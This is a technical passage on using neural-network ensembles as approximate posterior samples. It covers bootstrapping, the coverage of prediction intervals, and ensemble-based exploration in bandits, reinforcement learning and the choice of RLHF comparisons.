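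When inputs have many features, two randomly chosen inputs are often nearly unrelated, so predicting their outcomes jointly adds little to predicting them separately. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore use dyadic sampling, which picks two inputs at random and then draws ten inputs from those two, so that each usually appears several times. This repetition makes the score sensitive to disagreement among an ensemble's members. Suppose the true probability of "yes" at some input is 0.9. One ensemble's members all predict 0.5, while another has half its members at 0.9 and half at 0.1. For a single outcome, both ensembles have a log-loss of 1 bit. For ten outcomes at the same input, the first has a loss of 10 bits and the second an expected loss of about 5.7, because the first few outcomes usually shift most of the weight to the members that predict 0.9.

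### When resampling helps

The theoretical case for perturbing the data is the lower bound from the section on target noise. In that section's example, with 100 observations and signal-to-noise ratios of 1.9 and 0.1 in two directions, leaving out target noise made the result at least 0.79 nats worse.

The cause is that the ensemble has about half the correct variance in the direction the data determine well, and nine times the correct variance in the other. With a prior variance of 1, the average posterior precisions are 1 + 190 = 191 and 1 + 10 = 11, which correspond to posterior variances of 0.0052 and 0.091. Without target noise, the ensemble's variance in each direction is proportional to the square of the posterior variance, and the user can choose only the constant of proportionality. The best constant gives variances of 0.0028 and 0.83.

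For classification, Dwaracherla and colleagues bootstrap by giving each ensemble member a random subset of the examples. They tested this first on the Neural Testbed, a collection of artificial two-class problems whose labels come from randomly generated networks. The main comparison used examples with 100 input values each and ensembles of 100 members. When they scored the prediction for each test example separately, no ensemble was distinguishable from a single network. When they scored joint predictions for several examples together, a plain deep ensemble did somewhat better than a single network, and adding prior functions helped much more.

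They then added bootstrapping to the ensembles with prior functions, with the following effects:

| Test | Inputs scored separately | Joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Testbed, tuned for each problem | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Neural Testbed, one setting for all problems | No clear effect | Better |
| Neural Testbed, flipped labels | No significant effect | Better |
| CIFAR-10 | No gain; worse when keeping 50% of examples | No gain; worse when keeping 50% |
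| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | Better when keeping 90% | Better when keeping 75% or 90% |

The theory predicts a benefit when noise is uneven, and flipping labels creates such noise. On the Neural Testbed, Dwaracherla and colleagues changed a quarter of the labels in one class to the other. On CIFAR-10, they took a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes and gave them random labels from the other five. The benefit on CIFAR-10 appeared with ensembles of only ten members. In the testbed problems with ten inputs per example, the gains appeared mainly at intermediate amounts of data. With very few examples the prior matters most, and with very many the posterior is already narrow.

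The best scale for the prior functions differs between problems, and the second row of the table shows that bootstrapping also reduces the damage when the user cannot tune the scale for each one. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested ensembles of different sizes on CIFAR-10, randomising 1% of the labels and keeping the prior scale fixed. Bootstrapping could make the separate predictions worse with few members, but with more members it improved them, and it clearly improved joint predictions. They note that the fixed scale may not have been the best one, so some of this benefit might disappear with tuning.

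Better scores do not show that the ensemble members vary as much as they would under a proper bootstrap. Keeping each example with probability p and dividing its weight by p gives the weights a variance of (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.5 this is 1, as in the classic bootstrap. At p = 0.9 it is 0.11, so in large samples resampling the data produces only a ninth of the bootstrap variance. Yet on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, p = 0.9 was the only setting that improved both kinds of score. This may be partly because each wrong label is missing from some members' training data, which limits how far the ensemble as a whole can memorise it.

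The experiments support resampling mainly when the noise differs between inputs and the user needs joint predictions. Even then, keeping 75% or 90% of the examples is safer for networks than keeping half. Resampling may also be worth using when different seeds produce little variety, as in models whose loss has a single minimum and perhaps in small networks trained on fixed features. When the data are clean and the ensemble has only a few members, different seeds are usually enough for accurate predictions.

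Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested whether better joint predictions lead to better decisions. In their bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses one of four actions and observes a reward whose noise depends on the action. At each step, the program draws one ensemble member and takes the action for which that member predicts the highest reward. They measured regret, the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The plain ensemble had by far the highest regret. Prior functions reduced it substantially, and adding target noise reduced it further. Giving less weight to observations from noisier actions improved the version without target noise, but its regret remained higher than with target noise. The problem was linear and the program used the formulas for infinitely large ensembles, so the experiment confirms the linear theory but does not test it on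 networks.

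## Whether the intervals cover the truth

Good predictive scores don't show that an ensemble's intervals are wide enough. The frequentist test for this is coverage, which a researcher can measure in a simulation:

1. Choose a true function f, a noise level and a test input x.
2. Generate a dataset, run the whole procedure, including all the training, and compute a nominal 95% interval for f(x).
3. Repeat with 1,000 new datasets and count how many of the intervals contain f(x).

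A valid procedure should produce about 950 intervals that cover the truth, and chance alone can account for any count from about 936 to 964. A count of 830 means that the intervals are too narrow or centred in the wrong place.

A correct posterior can fail this test. In the earlier example with four observations and a N(0, 1) prior, the 95% posterior interval is the posterior mean ± 0.88. If the true θ is 0, the interval contains it in 97% of datasets. If θ is 2, coverage falls to 88%, and if θ is 3, to 76%, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Coverage averages exactly 95% over true values drawn from the prior. The sample mean ± 0.98 has 95% coverage for every θ, but it ignores the prior, so it is not the posterior interval.

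### As many parameters as examples

The usual guarantees for the bootstrap assume that there are far fewer parameters than examples. The online bootstrap's near-perfect coverage, for instance, came from regressions with at least 500 observations per input. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) studied the case where the two numbers are comparable. They simulated linear regressions with n = 500 examples and p coefficients, and computed 95% intervals for one coefficient by resampling either residuals or whole examples. Resampling residuals keeps the inputs fixed and creates new targets by adding randomly chosen fitting errors to the fitted values. Resampling whole examples, as the networks' recipe does, draws each input together with its target.

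The two methods fail in opposite directions. For least squares with independent Gaussian inputs, the formulas in the paper give these variances, relative to the correct one:

| Coefficients per example, p/n | Resampling residuals | Resampling examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Least squares fits part of the noise, so the residuals are too small. With p free coefficients and n observations, their variance is σ²(1 − p/n) instead of the noise variance σ². In the simulations, the resulting intervals missed the true coefficient 10–15% of the time at p/n = 0.3 and about 20% at 0.5.

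Resampling whole examples instead makes the intervals too wide. At p/n = 0.5, each refit has to estimate 250 coefficients from only about 316 distinct examples (63% of the 500), which is much less stable than fitting all 500. The intervals were 80% too wide and almost always contained the true value. Above p/n = 0.63, a large resample has fewer distinct examples than coefficients, so least squares no longer has a unique solution.

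Corrections exist, but they are specific to the problem. Enlarging each residual to undo the shrinkage corrects the intervals for least squares, but the standard version of this method for more outlier-resistant losses did not help. For resampled examples, El Karoui and Purdom moved the random weights slightly closer to 1. At p/n = 0.5, multiplying the weights' deviations from 1 by 0.92 gave accurate intervals, but multiplying them by 0.95 made the variance about 30% too large. The right factor also depends on the distribution of the inputs.

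More data does not help if the number of parameters grows at the same rate. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) found the same opposite errors at p/n = 0.3 for every sample size it tried. *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Liang and Ma, 2026) keeps the bootstrap but draws the new examples from a diffusion model trained on the data, so a resample contains no duplicates. This brought the variance close to the correct value for inputs with independent coordinates. Smoothing the observed examples did not achieve this, and neither did training the diffusion model on the residuals, which contain only part of the noise. The paper's theory covers only least squares with fewer coefficients than examples.

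Networks usually have more weights than examples. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, derived exact large-sample variances that cover this case too, for ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients) and for logistic regression. With a penalty close to zero, the variance estimates for ridge regression behave as follows:

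| Examples per parameter | Resampling examples | Resampling residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Far more than 1 | About right | About right |
| Somewhat more than 1 | Too large | Too small |
| Fewer than 1 | Too small | Too small |

In the last row, the model fits every training target almost exactly, so the residuals are practically zero and carry no information about the noise. Choosing the penalty that predicts best greatly reduces the shortfall, but with few examples per parameter, resampling still gives a smaller variance than the exact posterior does. When there are many examples per parameter, doubling their number divides the error in the variance from resampled examples by eight, while the variance itself only halves.

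These results don't carry over directly to a network, because a penalised model can be much less flexible than its number of weights suggests. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, study this in networks whose hidden layer stays at its random starting weights, so that training fits only the output layer, by linear regression on K random features. They prove that, for a broad class of random features, the features become increasingly redundant as K grows. The smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix Γ tends to zero, so the data barely constrain some combinations of output weights.

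With a penalty of strength λ, the number that governs the estimation error is the effective dimension,

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\Gamma(\Gamma+\lambda I)^{-1}\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\gamma_k}{\gamma_k+\lambda}$$

where the γₖ are the eigenvalues of Γ. Three features with eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 count as only 1.5 parameters when λ is 0.01. Ballarin and colleagues show that a normal-theory interval for a particular quantity, such as the prediction at one input, can be valid even when Γ is singular. The data must be informative about that quantity relative to the penalty. For the interval to cover the true function's value, the errors from the penalty and from the limited set of features must also be small compared with the interval's width. The guarantee holds for a given draw of the hidden layer, so it does not describe how predictions vary between seeds.

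### Intervals from four trainings

For a fully trained network, the seed adds variation that classical intervals do not allow for. Averaging many seeds on every resample would remove it, but 50 resamples with ten seeds each need 500 trainings. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, remove it with one extra network:

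1. Draw starting weights and train a network on the data as usual.
2. Train an auxiliary network from the same starting weights on the same inputs, but replace every target with the average output of untrained networks, which is zero for a standard initialisation.
3. Subtract the auxiliary network's prediction from that of the original network. (If the average output in step 2 is not zero, add it back.)

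This works because a very wide network trains like a linear model, as described in the section on random initialisation. If s is the network's starting function and L is the linear map that training applies to the errors at the training inputs, the two predictions are

$$s(x) + L_x\big(y - s(X)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s(x) + L_x\big(0 - s(X)\big)$$

The difference between the network's prediction and the auxiliary network's is $L_x y$, which does not contain s and equals the average prediction over infinitely many seeds. In the earlier example with two weights, the network predicts 1.2 + 0.8w at the query, where w is the starting value of the second weight. An auxiliary network trained on the target 0 predicts 0.8w, so the difference is 1.2 for every seed.

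The corrected predictor had a lower average squared error than a deep ensemble of five networks in all 16 tested combinations of dataset size and number of inputs, and it took two training runs instead of five.

What remains is data variability, and there are two cheap ways to measure it. Batching splits the data into m separate parts, computes a corrected prediction from each, and forms an ordinary t-interval from the m results. The cheap bootstrap computes one corrected prediction ψ from all the data and R more from resamples, and takes

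$$\psi \pm t_R\, S, \qquad S^2 = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}(\psi_j - \psi)^2$$

where $t_R$ is the critical value of a t-distribution with R degrees of freedom. In large samples, the resampled prediction varies around ψ as ψ varies around its target, and the two deviations are independent. Their ratio therefore follows a t-distribution even for R = 1.

An interval can be computed from only four trainings, using either two batches or the full data and one resample. But this gives only one deviation, which is a poor estimate of the spread, so the method uses a critical value of 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is then about five times as wide on average as one based on the true standard error. With R = 4, which takes ten trainings, it is only about a third wider.

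Huang and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data whose target is a sum of sines of the inputs. For each setting they generated 100 datasets and checked the interval at one point in the middle of the data. The baseline was Monte Carlo dropout. Each cell of the table gives the coverage and average width of 95% intervals:

| Inputs | Examples | Batching | Cheap bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
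| 2 | 128 | 98%, 0.044 | 98%, 0.057 | 93%, 0.056 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 96%, 0.015 | 97%, 0.021 | 96%, 0.029 |
| 16 | 128 | 95%, 0.107 | 99%, 0.157 | 99%, 0.157 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 95%, 0.039 | 97%, 0.055 | 87%, 0.076 |

Across the 16 settings, coverage was 95–99% for batching, 97–100% for the cheap bootstrap and 86–99% for dropout. With 100 repetitions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Coverage fell short in a few further experiments.

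The guarantee depends on conditions that ordinary training does not meet. The networks must be wide enough to behave linearly, and in the tests each hidden layer had 32 units per training example. Training must use squared error loss and the full dataset at every step, and it must run to convergence, so that the starting weights are the only source of training randomness. The loss also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting weights. Because this penalty does not vanish as the data grow, the effective dimension stays bounded and the bootstrap can work despite the huge number of weights. However, the penalty also means that the interval covers what the penalised network would learn from unlimited data, which is not exactly the true function. The tests are also easy in some respects, since the targets are smooth functions with almost no noise and the test point is far from the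 edge of the data.

### Retraining on simulated targets

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, work with networks of ordinary size. They keep the deep ensemble, and therefore its accuracy, and estimate the missing data variability separately. Each of the M members predicts both a mean and a noise variance. For each member:

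1. Train on the real data, and save a copy of the network when 70% of the training is done.
2. Simulate new targets at the training inputs from the member's own predicted means and noise variances.
3. Return to the saved copy and repeat the last 30% of training on the new targets.

Starting from the saved copy should keep the network near the same minimum, so that the difference between the two versions reflects the new targets and not a new seed. The average squared difference over members estimates the variance due to data, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}}$. The variance between the original members estimates the variance due to seeds, $\hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$. The interval is

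$$\text{ensemble mean} \pm t_{M-1}\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}/M}$$

Averaging the members divides only the seed variance by M. It cannot reduce the effect of the dataset, which all members share. The extra training takes 30% more computation than an ordinary ensemble.

On one simulated concrete-strength dataset, the variance from the data was 6.0 and the variance from the seeds was 6.5. The average of five ensemble members should therefore have a variance of about 6.0 + 6.5/5 = 7.3. The deep-ensemble interval in the comparison uses the variance between members without dividing it by five, which gives about 5.2. This overstates the effect of the seeds on the average, which partly makes up for leaving out the variance from the data.

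To measure coverage on realistic problems, Sluijterman and colleagues fitted random forests to eight standard regression datasets and treated the forests as the true function and noise level. They then simulated 100 new sets of targets for each problem, trained five-member ensembles on each, and computed the coverage of 80% intervals at every test input. The table converts their scores into the root-mean-square difference between actual and nominal coverage, in percentage points. Concrete Dropout is dropout with a learned dropout rate.

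| Simulation | Bootstrapped deep ensemble | Deep ensemble | Concrete Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 28 | 33 | 28 |
| Concrete strength | 16 | 29 | 39 |
| Energy use | 20 | 26 | 12 |
| Robot arm | 9 | 8 | 71 |
| Naval propulsion | 14 | 19 | 55 |
| Power plant | 29 | 35 | 60 |
| Yacht | 33 | 37 | 33 |
| Wine quality | 9 | 16 | 51 |

Retraining improved the deep ensemble on seven of the eight problems, but large gaps remain between nominal and actual coverage. The typical gap is 29 points, so many nominal 80% intervals cover the truth only about 50% of the time, or less.

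An ensemble trained on ordinary resamples did much worse, with a typical gap of 79 points on the robot arm, so its coverage must have been close to zero almost everywhere, even though its intervals were nearly as wide as the deep ensemble's. Resampling often reduces accuracy by around 20%, which seems too little to explain this, so the comparison is weak evidence against resampling.

### What an average over inputs hides

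Researchers usually check prediction intervals on real data by counting how many held-out outcomes fall inside them, which gives one average over all inputs. If the intervals cover the outcome 100% of the time at half the inputs and 60% at the other half, the average is 80%. A user can also reach the target average by scaling every interval by the same factor, without giving any of them the right coverage at its own input.

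Held-out outcomes also contain noise, which can hide errors in the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prediction has a standard error of 0.2. 95% prediction intervals that ignore the standard error still have 94.5% coverage. In the power-plant simulation, the bootstrapped ensemble's typical coverage gap was about 3 points for prediction intervals and 29 for intervals around the true function. The second figure is the relevant one for epistemic uncertainty, but nobody can compute it on real data, where the true function is unknown.

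### Why spread cannot make up for bias

Most of these intervals rely on the predictions being centred on the truth. If the predictions are biased by one standard error, a 95% interval covers the truth 83% of the time. If the bias stays fixed while the dataset quadruples, the standard error halves and coverage falls to 48%. Quadrupling the dataset again reduces coverage to 2%, because the interval keeps narrowing around the wrong value.

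In the Boston housing simulation, the networks' predictions at some inputs were consistently too high or too low across the 100 datasets. Sluijterman and colleagues attribute the low coverage at those inputs to this bias. Retraining reveals little of the bias because the simulated targets come from the biased network. They also advise against trusting such intervals where there is little training data.

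The bootstrap can estimate bias by comparing the average refit with the original fit, but Clarté and colleagues show that this misses nearly all the bias in ridge regression when there are many examples per parameter. Each doubling of that number divides the true squared bias by 4 but the bootstrap's estimate by 16.

One remedy is to make the model more flexible and then measure the uncertainty that the extra flexibility brings. Benevedes and Thaler (2025), in *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with w_i f_i Ensembles*, do this for a problem in particle physics, which is to estimate how much more probable an observation x is under one process than under another. They train M networks $f_i$, freeze them, and model the logarithm of the ratio as

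$$\log r(x) = \sum_{i} w_i f_i(x)$$

This method fits the weights $w_i$ on separate data and computes their uncertainty with the sandwich formula. Resampling only makes the networks differ, and the interval comes from the uncertainty in the fitted weights instead of the spread between networks.

In a test with two overlapping normal distributions, ensembles of two or four networks gave too little coverage, while 16 networks reached the nominal level. Estimating what fraction of a sample of particle jets came from quarks rather than gluons was harder and needed 32 networks, each trained on its own resample. Networks trained on 32 separate parts of the data did worse, probably because each was too poor a model.

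Larger ensembles helped here because some combination of their members came closer to the true ratio. Adding members does not help by itself. An ensemble of 32 with equal weights still had a clear bias and too little coverage, though its intervals also left out the uncertainty in the ratio. The fitted weights were far from equal, and some were negative. Very large ensembles can lose coverage again because the sandwich formula assumes far fewer weights than data points.

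## Using ensemble members as posterior samples in decisions

A program that learns by acting has to choose between the action that looks best so far and actions that would give it more information. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses posterior samples to make this choice. An ensemble can provide approximate samples when the exact posterior is impractical to compute, as it is for neural networks.

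### Thompson sampling

In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly picks an action and observes a noisy reward for that action only. In each round, Thompson sampling does the following:

1. Draw one hypothesis from the posterior. The hypothesis gives an expected reward for every action.
2. Take the action that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. Update the posterior with the observed reward.

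The program therefore picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. It occasionally tries an action with poor but uncertain prospects, and stops trying it once the data show that it is inferior.

Thompson sampling has to take the expected rewards of all the actions from a single sampled hypothesis. Suppose one action certainly pays 1, and twenty others all pay the same unknown amount θ, with posterior N(0, 1). Thompson sampling then tries one of the twenty in the first round with probability 16%, which is the probability that they are better. If it drew a separate value for each of the twenty, at least one would exceed 1 with probability 97%. Each action has the same distribution on its own in both cases, and only the joint distribution differs. An ensemble member meets the requirement because it is one function that predicts the reward of every action.

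### Ensemble sampling

Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, replaced the posterior with M models that the program updates after every reward. In their main example, the linear bandit, each action is a vector a with expected reward $a^\top\theta$, the noise has variance σ², and θ has a Gaussian prior with covariance Σ. The algorithm is:

1. Draw M parameter vectors $\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_M$ from the prior.
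2. In each round, pick one member at random and take the action with the highest reward under that member.
3. Observe the reward R. For every member m, draw new noise $w_m \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$ and update the member as if the reward had been $R + w_m$:

$$\tilde\theta_m \leftarrow \Sigma'\left(\Sigma^{-1}\tilde\theta_m + \frac{a\,(R+w_m)}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \Sigma' = \left(\Sigma^{-1} + \frac{aa^\top}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1}$$

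4. Replace Σ with Σ′ and return to step 2.

Every member learns from every reward, whichever member chose the action. This is sample-then-optimise done one observation at a time. Each member keeps the noise it receives with each reward, so the program never has to revisit old data.

Lu and Van Roy prove that the members are exact, independent posterior samples if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In ensemble sampling the actions depend on the members, so the result no longer holds. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives an unknown reward θ with prior N(0, 1). If the ensemble has a single member and its prior draw is −0.3, the program never tries the second action, so it gets no data on it and the member never changes. After a thousand rounds the posterior for θ is still N(0, 1), but the member's value must be negative, because the program has never tried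 the second action. Given this history, the member is therefore not a random draw from the posterior. This cannot happen with a fixed dataset, because the members' noise does not affect which inputs are in the data.

Thompson sampling draws a new hypothesis in each round, so in this example it would soon try the second action. An ensemble gets stuck on the first action only if all its prior draws are negative, which has a probability of about 0.1% with ten members. Working out how many members are enough is much harder with many actions and parameters.

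### How large the ensemble must be

The theorems bound regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best action. Lu and Van Roy stated that, with K actions and T rounds, ensemble sampling loses at most ε more per round than Thompson sampling (as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst actions) if

$$M \ge \frac{4K}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{4KT}{\epsilon^3}$$

The required number of ensemble members grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, but it is large. For 50 actions, 2,000 rounds and ε = 0.03, it is about 5 million.

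Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), with Lu and Van Roy among the co-authors, found a mistake in the last step of the proof in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*. The proof considers the actions Thompson sampling would choose given the data ensemble sampling collected, and treats their total regret as that of running Thompson sampling from the start. In the example with two actions, a stuck ensemble collects no data on θ, so Thompson sampling based on its history would choose the second action half the time forever. Thompson sampling run from the start would collect data and settle on the better action.

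Qin and colleagues proved a different bound, on regret averaged over true parameters drawn from the prior:

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le \iota\sqrt{dT\,H(A^*)} + \eta\,T\sqrt{\frac{K\log(6TM)}{M}}$$

Here d is the number of parameters, H(A\*) is the prior entropy of the best action, and ι and η depend on the scale of the rewards. The first term is the known regret bound for exact Thompson sampling, and the second bounds the extra regret from using a finite ensemble. The two are of similar size once M reaches about KT/d. With 100 actions, 10 parameters and 10,000 rounds, this is around 100,000 members, or ten per decision, whereas exact Thompson sampling needs only one draw per decision.

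Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) proved in *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* that an ensemble of size proportional to $d\log T$ is enough for regret of order $(d\log T)^{5/2}\sqrt T$. Their bound holds for any fixed true parameter of bounded length and allows infinitely many actions. Like most analyses of randomised exploration, the proof relies on optimism. In each round, the program needs a reasonable chance of using a model whose best predicted reward is at least as high as the true best reward. When it uses such a model, it either does well or receives a lower reward than predicted, which corrects the model.

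This is fairly easy to show for Thompson sampling, because each round brings fresh randomness. For an ensemble, one must show that old noise still spreads the members in every direction after a series of actions that the noise influenced. Janz and colleagues controlled the members' average squared deviation in each direction. A single member can account for a large average, so they could guarantee only one optimistic model in the ensemble. This made their regret bound worse than Thompson sampling's by a factor of about d. They also had to flip the sign of the chosen member's deviation at random.

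Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, removed both the sign flips and the extra factor. In any one direction, each round adds an independent Gaussian step to every member's deviation. The step's typical size depends on the chosen action but is the same for all members. The deviations therefore behave like independent Brownian motions, which are continuous random walks, observed at times that depend on the actions. The proof shows that, with high probability, at least a tenth of the walks are above the required level at all times at once, so the program's choices cannot lead to a moment when too few members are optimistic.

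The same paper shows that an ensemble with at most d/2 members can have regret that grows in proportion to T. Suppose the actions are all vectors of length up to 1. The action that maximizes a member's predicted reward then points along that member's parameter vector, and updates keep this vector in the span of the members' prior draws. With d/2 members, a true parameter pointing in a random direction has on average half its squared length in this span. The best achievable reward is therefore about 71% of the maximum, however long the program runs.

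Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, came closer to this limit by redrawing all the members' noise whenever the information in some direction has doubled. In a linear model, redrawing takes one sample from a known Gaussian for each member. For a network, it would presumably mean retraining every member on all past data with new noise, which ensemble sampling avoids.

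The table leaves out constants and, in the regret bounds, logarithms of T:

| Analysis | Members needed | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | KT/d | √(dT log K), averaged over the prior |
| Janz and colleagues (2023) | d log T | d^(5/2) √T |
| Janz and colleagues (2026) | d log T | d^(3/2) √T |
| Hwang and Oh | d log d + d log log T | d^(3/2) √T |
| Exact Thompson sampling | none | d^(3/2) √T |

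The constants in these theorems are too large to be useful for choosing an ensemble size. With 10 parameters, 10,000 rounds and a failure probability of 4%, the sharp 2026 analysis requires about 276,000 members. Much smaller ensembles work in experiments. Lu and Van Roy tested ensembles on a bandit whose rewards came from a single artificial neuron with 100 inputs. An ensemble of ten models had lower regret than the best-tuned ε-greedy rule, which usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise takes a random one.

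### Following one member for a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which states the program encounters later. A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Its training target is the immediate reward plus γ times the network's own prediction for the best action in the next state, where γ is a discount slightly below 1.

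In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) used as ensemble members several output heads that share the network's earlier layers. The program picks a head at random before each episode and follows it for the whole episode. All the heads learn from the stored experience, but each uses its own predictions in its training targets.

A chain of N states shows why the program should keep to one head. The chain has a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end, so the program must keep moving right for a long time before it learns anything useful. Strategies that do not plan exploration over several steps need at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, or over 500,000 when N is 30. In tests of 2,000 episodes, only bootstrapped DQN succeeded on long chains. Choosing a new head at every step failed because the program could start moving right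 under one hypothesis and turn back under the next. Following the majority vote of the heads also failed.

Training each head on its own targets also matters. If a head predicts a high value for an untried action far along the chain, its targets gradually pass that value back to earlier states. When the program follows this head, it goes all the way to the untried action.

On 49 Atari games, a network with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than DQN, with roughly similar peak performance. On 14 games, it scored 0.62 on a normalised measure of the reward collected during early training, compared with 0.29 for DQN and 0.37 for the best previous exploration method.

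In the Atari experiments with Bootstrapped DQN, Osband and colleagues trained every head on all the data, so there was no bootstrap despite the name. They did this to save computation, having found that performance was similar whatever share of the data each head received. The heads differed only in their starting weights and in the targets that resulted from them. This fits the later finding that seeds usually contribute more disagreement than resampling does.

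### Exploring before the first reward

A program may also start out without having found any reward. If all the observed rewards are zero, they are zero in every resample too. Each head's target is then zero plus γ times its own prediction for the next state, so a prediction of zero everywhere fits all the data. Networks tend to extend this prediction to states they have never visited. No head then predicts a higher value for going anywhere new, and if moving has a small cost, they all predict the highest value for staying put. Different starting weights can keep some variety among the heads, as in the Atari games, but the 2016 paper warned that this would not always be enough.

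Prior functions provide the missing variety, because each member keeps much of its random function at unvisited states. Random values that average zero still encourage exploration, because the program chooses the action with the highest value. For example, if two untried actions have independent N(0, 1) values, the higher value averages about 0.56.

In their 2018 paper on prior functions, Osband and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the chain, now often called the deep-sea task. The program starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and falls one row per step, moving left or right. The action that moves it right varies at random from cell to cell. Each move right subtracts 0.01/N from its reward, and it receives the reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Every other strategy yields a total of zero or less, so a program that learns only from the rewards it has seen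 will learn to avoid moving right.

Finding the reward with random actions takes about 2^N episodes, or over 10¹⁸ for the largest grid (N = 60). Ensembles of 20 members with prior functions solved grids of this size within 500,000 episodes, and their learning time grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without prior functions beat ε-greedy but failed on large grids. Adding a penalty that pulled each member's weights towards its own starting values hardly helped at any strength.

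Whenever the program reaches a new part of the grid, some member must predict a value for the next unseen state high enough to outweigh the penalty for going there. The program then reaches that state in an episode in which it follows this member, so no member's predictions have to cover the whole route in advance.

In a second test, a program had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. It received a penalty for moving the cart and a reward only when the pole was upright and centred. The ensemble with prior functions was the only method that earned a positive total. Adding prior functions also greatly improved exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which hundreds of steps can pass between rewards. In 2016, bootstrapped DQN had found the first key in this game but had not properly learned from it.

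### Dropout and epistemic neural networks

Some researchers treat dropout's varying predictions as posterior samples, which made it the main rival to ensembles at the time. Osband and colleagues point out that dropout training minimises an average loss over the examples, so duplicating the whole dataset leaves the loss unchanged. The spread of its predictions is therefore the same after 10,000 observations as after 10 in the same proportions, while a posterior's standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about 32. So a program that explores with dropout may never stop exploring. Later versions adjust the dropout rate to the data, which reduces the problem.

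Lu and Van Roy compared an ensemble, dropout and ε-greedy on a bandit with 100 actions whose rewards came from a two-layer network. Dropout appeared to do worse than ε-greedy at all four dropout rates they tried, and an ensemble of moderate size clearly beat both. They had developed the ensemble methods themselves, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

Epistemic neural networks, which Osband and others introduced in 2021, generalize ensembles. The network receives an extra random input z, called the epistemic index, and each value of z gives a different coherent function of the ordinary inputs. In an ensemble, z is the member's number. Other designs need not train a separate network for each value of z.

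### Exploration as a test of the posterior

Successful exploration is only weak evidence that ensemble members are accurate posterior samples. A decision depends on which action a member ranks highest, and this often depends little on how widely the members are spread. For example, if one action has a known reward of 0 and the posterior for another action's reward is centred on 0, Thompson sampling picks each half the time, even if the spread is ten times too large.

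Too wide a spread also has very different effects from too narrow a spread. A spread that is too wide makes the program explore longer than necessary, and the regret bounds grow in proportion to the width. If the spread is too narrow, the program may never try the best action, in which case it loses the same amount in every round.

The theorems apply to ensembles deliberately made wider than the posterior. With 10 parameters and 10,000 rounds, Janz and colleagues (2026) scale up the noise until the members' standard deviation is between about 480 and 600 times the posterior's. Such an ensemble has guaranteed low long-run regret but would be useless for constructing intervals. Analyses of Thompson sampling for a fixed true parameter also widen the posterior, though by less.

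Failed exploration is more informative about an ensemble's spread than successful exploration. When ensembles without prior functions stop exploring on the deep-sea task, their spread is clearly too small where they have no data. Ensembles with prior functions succeed, so their spread there is large enough, but a much larger spread might also have worked.

### Choosing which answers people compare

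Since 2023, researchers have applied these methods to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Human comparisons are expensive, so the choice of pairs matters. Developers usually sample both responses from the language model. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes an early alternative, which draws one ensemble member for each prompt and uses it to generate both responses.

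Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared several ways of picking two responses from 100 candidates. Two of them used an epistemic neural network:

- Infomax picks the pair for which the predicted probability of a person's choice varies most across draws of z.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two values of z and takes the favourite response under each, redrawing if they are the same.

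Double Thompson sampling needed the fewest comparisons to reach high performance, beating infomax, ordinary sampling and the best method that used a single reward model. A likely weakness of infomax is that it can select bad responses for comparison. If all members rank responses C and D below A but differ on which of the two is better, infomax may compare C with D. Double Thompson sampling normally would not, since no member ranks either one first.

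Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a larger language model, with nine billion parameters. They attached 100 small trainable networks to its reward model, each with its own prior function, which added less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses and used the infomax rule to pick the pair to compare. Fewer than 20,000 comparisons gave the same performance as 200,000 with the conventional method, which collects all the comparisons before training.

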